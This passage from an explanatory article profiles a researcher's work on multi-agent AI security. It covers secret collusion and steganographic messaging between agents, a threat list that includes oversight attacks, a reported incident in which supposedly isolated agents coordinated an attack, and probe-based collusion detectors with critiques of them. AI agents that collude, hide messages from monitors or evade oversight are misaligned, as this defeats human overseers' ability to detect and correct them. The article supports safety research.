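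The theorems show that undetectable messages are possible under certain conditions, including a shared key, but not that agents would meet those conditions or have any reason to try. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models can and will collude.

He helped organise a workshop on such questions at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in New Orleans on 16 December 2023. NeurIPS's *Multi-Agent Security* lists five other organisers: Hawra Milani, Klaudia Krawiecka, Swapneel Mehta, Carla Cremer and Strohmeier. In the call for papers, Mehta (2023) described it as the first workshop on multi-agent security and said that specialists in cybersecurity, AI and policy had few places to share what they knew. The programme included 16 contributed papers. In his keynote, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond (2023) argued that systems of many advanced agents pose different kinds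 of risk from single agents, and that too few people were working on them.

Lewis Hammond, the keynote speaker, also co-wrote Schroeder de Witt's first major paper on the subject. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) describes how AI agents might secretly coordinate against the interests of others. It reports that the models of the time had only a limited ability to do so, although GPT-4 was markedly better than earlier ones. Strohmeier and Torr were also co-authors, so the paper brought together people from his doctorate, the steganography work and the workshop.

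### Mentoring

The paper's lead author, Sumeet Motwani, was a fellow of MATS, whose fellows work with a mentor for 12 weeks in Berkeley. MATS lists the paper among its fellows' work but does not say who mentored Motwani on it.

Schroeder de Witt is a MATS mentor. An earlier MATS programme page, *Cooperative AI*, lists him in that stream while he was still a postdoctoral researcher. Multi-agent security has since become a separate stream. William Anderson, a MATS fellow with the Oxford Witt Lab, describes himself as working in the "Multiagent Security stream" under Schroeder de Witt.

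His role in LASR Labs is less clear. LASR Labs runs a 13-week programme in London in which teams of three or four write a paper on AI safety with an experienced supervisor. One of its 2024 teams consisted of Yohan Mathew, Ollie Matthews, Robert McCarthy and Joan Velja. Their announcement, *Hidden in Plain Text*, lists Nandi Schoots and Dylan Cope as the supervisors. Schroeder de Witt is a co-author of the team's paper, but the announcement does not describe him as a supervisor or mentor. The paper found that language models can begin to hide messages from an overseer as an unintended result of how training rewards them.

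## The multi-agent security programme and his public views

After the 2023 workshop, Schroeder de Witt began to turn its subject into a research programme. In May 2025 he released a research agenda, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, as its only listed author. The April 2026 revision lists 24 authors. *Open Challenges* argues that developers cannot make a group of AI agents secure just by securing each agent (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025).

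### How safe agents can form an unsafe system

They call this "non-compositional" security. The term applies wherever two or more AI agents make their own decisions and affect one another, by exchanging messages or by changing something they share, such as a database or a market. Testing one agent alone can't show what the others will do with the information it passes on.

Private information can leak from such a system even if nobody attacks it. Suppose an employee visits a clinic every Tuesday for 12 weeks, and three AI agents handle her office paperwork:

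- The calendar agent can see her medical appointments but must not reveal what they are. It tells the other agents only that she is busy on Tuesday afternoons.
- The travel agent books her a taxi back to the office each week. It knows the pick-up address but not the reason for the trip, and it may send receipts to the expenses agent.
- The expenses agent may summarise anything it receives for her manager. Its summary lists 12 Tuesday taxis from the same address.

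The manager looks up the address, finds a cancer clinic and guesses the diagnosis. All three agents followed their rules and none passed on a medical record, so an engineer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The agenda lists ten overlapping classes of threat.

| Class of threat | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Privacy and information integrity | Private or false information spreads as agents summarise and pass on each other's work |
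| Collusion and exfiltration | Agents coordinate or leak data through messages that look ordinary |
| Exploitation | Some agents live off the work or data of others |
| Swarm attacks | Many agents together overwhelm a target that could withstand any one of them |
| Heterogeneous attacks | Someone splits a harmful task among models with different strengths and safeguards |
| Oversight attacks | Agents evade or undermine the systems that supervise them |
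| Cascade attacks | A fault in one agent spreads through the network |
| Conflict and social dilemmas | Agents with different goals escalate a dispute or exhaust a shared resource |
| Physical attacks | One compromised robot feeds false sensor readings to the whole fleet |
| Sociotechnical threats | Many apparently independent agents mislead people or sway public opinion |

The evidence for these classes is uneven. For heterogeneous attacks, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues, who split harmful coding tasks between a capable model that refused such requests and a weaker one that did not. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. For cascades, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it,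 and they were not AI agents. The agenda also deliberately includes threats that have not yet been widely observed.

Agents have already coordinated without permission outside experiments. According to the University of Oxford's summary of an investigation by the evaluation group METR, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate in July 2026, and some 700 of them took part in a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson cites this and two other incidents as evidence that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group. He appears to be a co-author of the agenda and therefore not an independent source.

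*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), which Schroeder de Witt co-wrote, tests the central claim that safe agents can form an unsafe group. The researchers compared groups of agents with single agents in three environments, using several underlying models and several ways of organising the group. The groups were more vulnerable in most configurations. Teams of specialists did better at ordinary tasks but were up to 3.8 times more vulnerable, so a developer who tested only their performance would miss the risk. Letting agents see more of each other's memory or communicate more freely did not reliably help. The results support the claim, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied with the model, environment and design, so a group is not always more vulnerable than a single agent.

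### Trade-offs and proposed research

Securing a group of agents can make it less useful. In the clinic example, a rule could exclude anything connected with a medical appointment from the manager's summary, but the summary would then omit 12 genuine taxi fares.

The agenda includes measurements of how much one defence against hidden messages harms agents' work. The defence is to reword everything that agents write to each other, which should scramble any message hidden in the original wording. Schroeder de Witt and others tried this on ChatDev, a system in which AI agents write software together. Without rewording, the agents fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts to program simple games. They succeeded in four with rewording, and in three when the rewording took account of context. Some capacity for hidden messages still remained.

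Security measures can also conflict. If agents prove their identity with cryptographic keys, an impostor will find it harder to join the group. But colluding agents could use the same keys to confirm that a hidden message came from a partner, and an investigator could no longer pose as one of them to find out whether a secret channel exists.

The paper calls for research on communication protocols, monitoring, records of where information came from, and ways to contain damage and trace its cause. It also calls for restrictions built into the agents' environment, which would apply whether or not anyone notices an attack. One existing example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed to defend against prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read. One model plans the task using only the user's request, while another reads the untrusted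 text but cannot use tools. A conventional program then checks each action against fixed rules about where data may go. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard test with little loss of performance, but protecting a whole network of agents this way is still an open problem.

### Whether he founded the field

The agenda's abstract introduces multi-agent security as "a new field", and the agenda traces the term to the 2023 workshop, where Schroeder de Witt was one of six organisers.

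Many of the problems are much older. In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied how a network can reach agreement when some of its members send false messages. Two years later Gustavus Simmons published his "prisoners' problem", in which two inmates must plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. It became the standard model for steganography. By 2008 Los Angeles International Airport was using game theory to plan security against attackers who adapt. Hedin and Moradian published a security framework for multi-agent systems in 2015.

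Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge this history. They argue that earlier frameworks mostly dealt with agents that followed fixed protocols, whereas modern agents write free-form language, use tools and can adapt to each other. Their scope also includes the people and institutions around the agents. These differences are real, but they describe a new setting for an established subject more than a new subject.

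The agenda's closest predecessor is a report that the Cooperative AI Foundation published three months earlier, in February 2025. Hammond, the workshop's keynote speaker, was its lead author, and Schroeder de Witt was one of its 44 authors. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) survey the risks from interacting agents more broadly, including simple failures to coordinate, and "multi-agent security" is one of ten headings in their list of risks. The agenda covers only multi-agent security, and adds models of possible attackers and a list of research problems. It also adapts five of its case studies from the report.

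Other researchers now work on the same questions. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026), a paper about private information leaking between agents, cites the agenda. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how safe agents fail together, recommends that researchers state which features of a system's design they varied, because the same design may be safer with one model and riskier with another. The revised agenda lists many other taxonomies published since its first version, including a Microsoft list of 27 ways AI agents fail. This suggests that Schroeder de Witt identified an important subject early, but not that the others took it from him. He has a good claim to have helped name the field and set out its research problems, but calling him its founder overstates his part.

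### Detecting collusion from inside the models

The lab's best-known work in this programme is about whether an overseer can detect collusion by looking inside the agents instead of reading their messages. According to the University of Oxford, WIRED featured the research. Schroeder de Witt supervised the project, and Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. The latest version of the paper, from autumn 2026, lists him at University College London, which may explain his visiting title at Oxford.

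The researchers built a benchmark, NARCBench, with three parts. In the first, four agents form a committee and vote on a decision, such as whom to hire. In half the runs, two of them have secret instructions to push through a particular result and can plan together in private beforehand. The researchers trained their detectors on the 50 scenarios in this part, then tested them, without further training, on six other kinds of task, including code review and news writing, and on blackjack.

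In the blackjack game, one agent counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. The two agents invent a new code before each game, and two honest agents play alongside them.

Each detector starts with a probe, a simple classifier that reads an agent's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. From the committee runs, the researchers found a direction, d, along which the activations of colluding and honest agents tend to differ. An agent with activations z then gets the score

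s = z · d

which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. A higher score means that the agent's activity looks more like a colluder's.

The researchers tried five ways of turning the four agents' activations into one result for the group. Suppose the agents score 2.2, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The simplest method takes the highest score, 2.2. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which gives 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. If the topic of conversation raised all four scores to about 2, the first method would still give a suspiciously high result, but the second would give one near zero. To use the second method, though, the researchers have to assume how many agents are colluding. A third method measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the scores. The other two each train a further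 classifier, one on the pattern of scores and the other on the activations themselves.

The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluding run higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best and worst of the five methods for each model on blackjack, and the best on the other new tasks.

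| Model | Blackjack, best method | Blackjack, worst method | Other tasks, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The widely quoted range of 0.99 to 1.00 therefore comes from using the best method for each model, chosen after the researchers had seen the results. No single method reached 0.99 on all four models, and at least one did worse than chance on GPT-OSS.

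A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, because an overseer has to choose the score that triggers it. On the tasks other than blackjack, the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs when the researchers set the false-alarm rate at 1%. That figure is rough, because with at most 36 honest runs, a single false alarm would have exceeded the limit.

An AI monitor that read only the conversation did badly at detecting collusion in blackjack. Cullen told the University of Oxford that when the team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it marked every run as collusion, including the honest ones. In the paper, a Claude Sonnet model that had seen examples from the committee task caught 11 of the 20 colluding games. The comparison shows that a reader who didn't know what to look for could learn little from the table talk, but a reader with examples of similar codes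 might do better.

In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman raised a more serious problem in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* Every colluder in NARCBench had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman created agents that received the instruction but refused it, and the NARCBench probe could not tell these agents from real colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained on both groups reached 1.00, but fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the model's input.

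Mohsin and Rahman's experiments covered committees and code review, not blackjack, but the blackjack colluders also had instructions, so the near-perfect scores may partly reflect those instructions. Mohsin and Rahman did find some trace of the decision itself. When agents with identical prompts chose freely whether to collude, a probe trained on their choices reached 0.73 with the instruction removed.

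Rose and colleagues had also tested their detectors on pairs of agents that hadn't been instructed to collude. The agents were meant to check each other's work, but a software fault kept them from seeing enough of it. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work anyway. The best of the five detection methods scored 0.73, and three were no better than chance. It isn't clear that the agents were colluding, since they may just have shown poor judgement.

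The method also needs access to every agent's activations. A company that runs all its own agents on open models has this access, and so do the developers of closed models. But if two companies' agents negotiate, neither company can normally inspect the other's model. The main experiments used only four agents, whereas real systems may contain hundreds.

### Perfect stealth and security by design

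Schroeder de Witt's main public argument about AI risk is that people will not always be able to detect what agents are doing. His Foresight Institute warning about "perfect stealth" is one version of this argument. *Secret Collusion*, his group's post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research forum, describes attacks that would defeat any monitor that cannot see inside the agents. Platform designers would then be "the last line of defense". By April 2026, he and his co-authors were calling for systems that are secure by design, with limits on agents' permissions, resources and shared data to cap the harm they can do.

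But the steganography theorems cover only an observer who sees the content, and a message that such an observer can't detect can still leave traces inside the model that wrote it. The blackjack experiment is evidence, though weaker than it first appeared, that an overseer with access to the model can detect collusion that is hard to see in the conversation.

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, dated 10 June 2026, Schroeder de Witt argues that looking inside a model works only if the overseer can understand what is there, and that deliberate obfuscation can prevent this. He cites work by Draguns and colleagues on hiding behaviour inside a neural network using cryptography. That work shows what someone who tampers with a model could do, but it is not evidence that agents would learn to hide their activity this way by themselves.

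The note's main argument is that limiting how much information leaks may not limit the harm. It builds on a problem the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a program. The program sends its owner a bill and could hide some of the data in the exact amount. If the customer can't prevent this, the usual defence is to reduce how much information the bill can carry.

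Suppose the customer's record contains 10,000 bits and the bill can secretly carry only one. An ordinary faulty program would probably leak something trivial. But if the program and the owner are both intelligent agents, they may recognise that the most valuable fact is whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, which takes only one bit to send. Only 0.01% of the record has leaked, but the customer may suffer most of the possible damage.

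Schroeder de Witt accepts that the usual defence, restricting how much information can leak, still limits harm if the agents don't choose strategically what to leak, if they have no shared idea of which fact matters, or if the channel is too small to carry even the most damaging fact. Otherwise, he concludes, designers should also limit what agents can do with leaked information.

He also expects progress in AI to help colluding agents more than their overseers, because the planning and tool use that make agents valuable also help them coordinate in secret. The note gives no experimental evidence for this, and his lab's NARCBench study offers weak evidence against it. The detectors in that study generally worked better on larger models, but it covered only four models, too few to establish a trend.

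His policy advice is general. He warns that audits and undercover tests may fail against agents that can authenticate each other. This concern is relevant to proposals to give every AI agent a verifiable identity. He also suggests that regulators consider what information agents hold in common, as well as which agents may communicate with each other, but acknowledges that it is unclear how anyone could regulate this.
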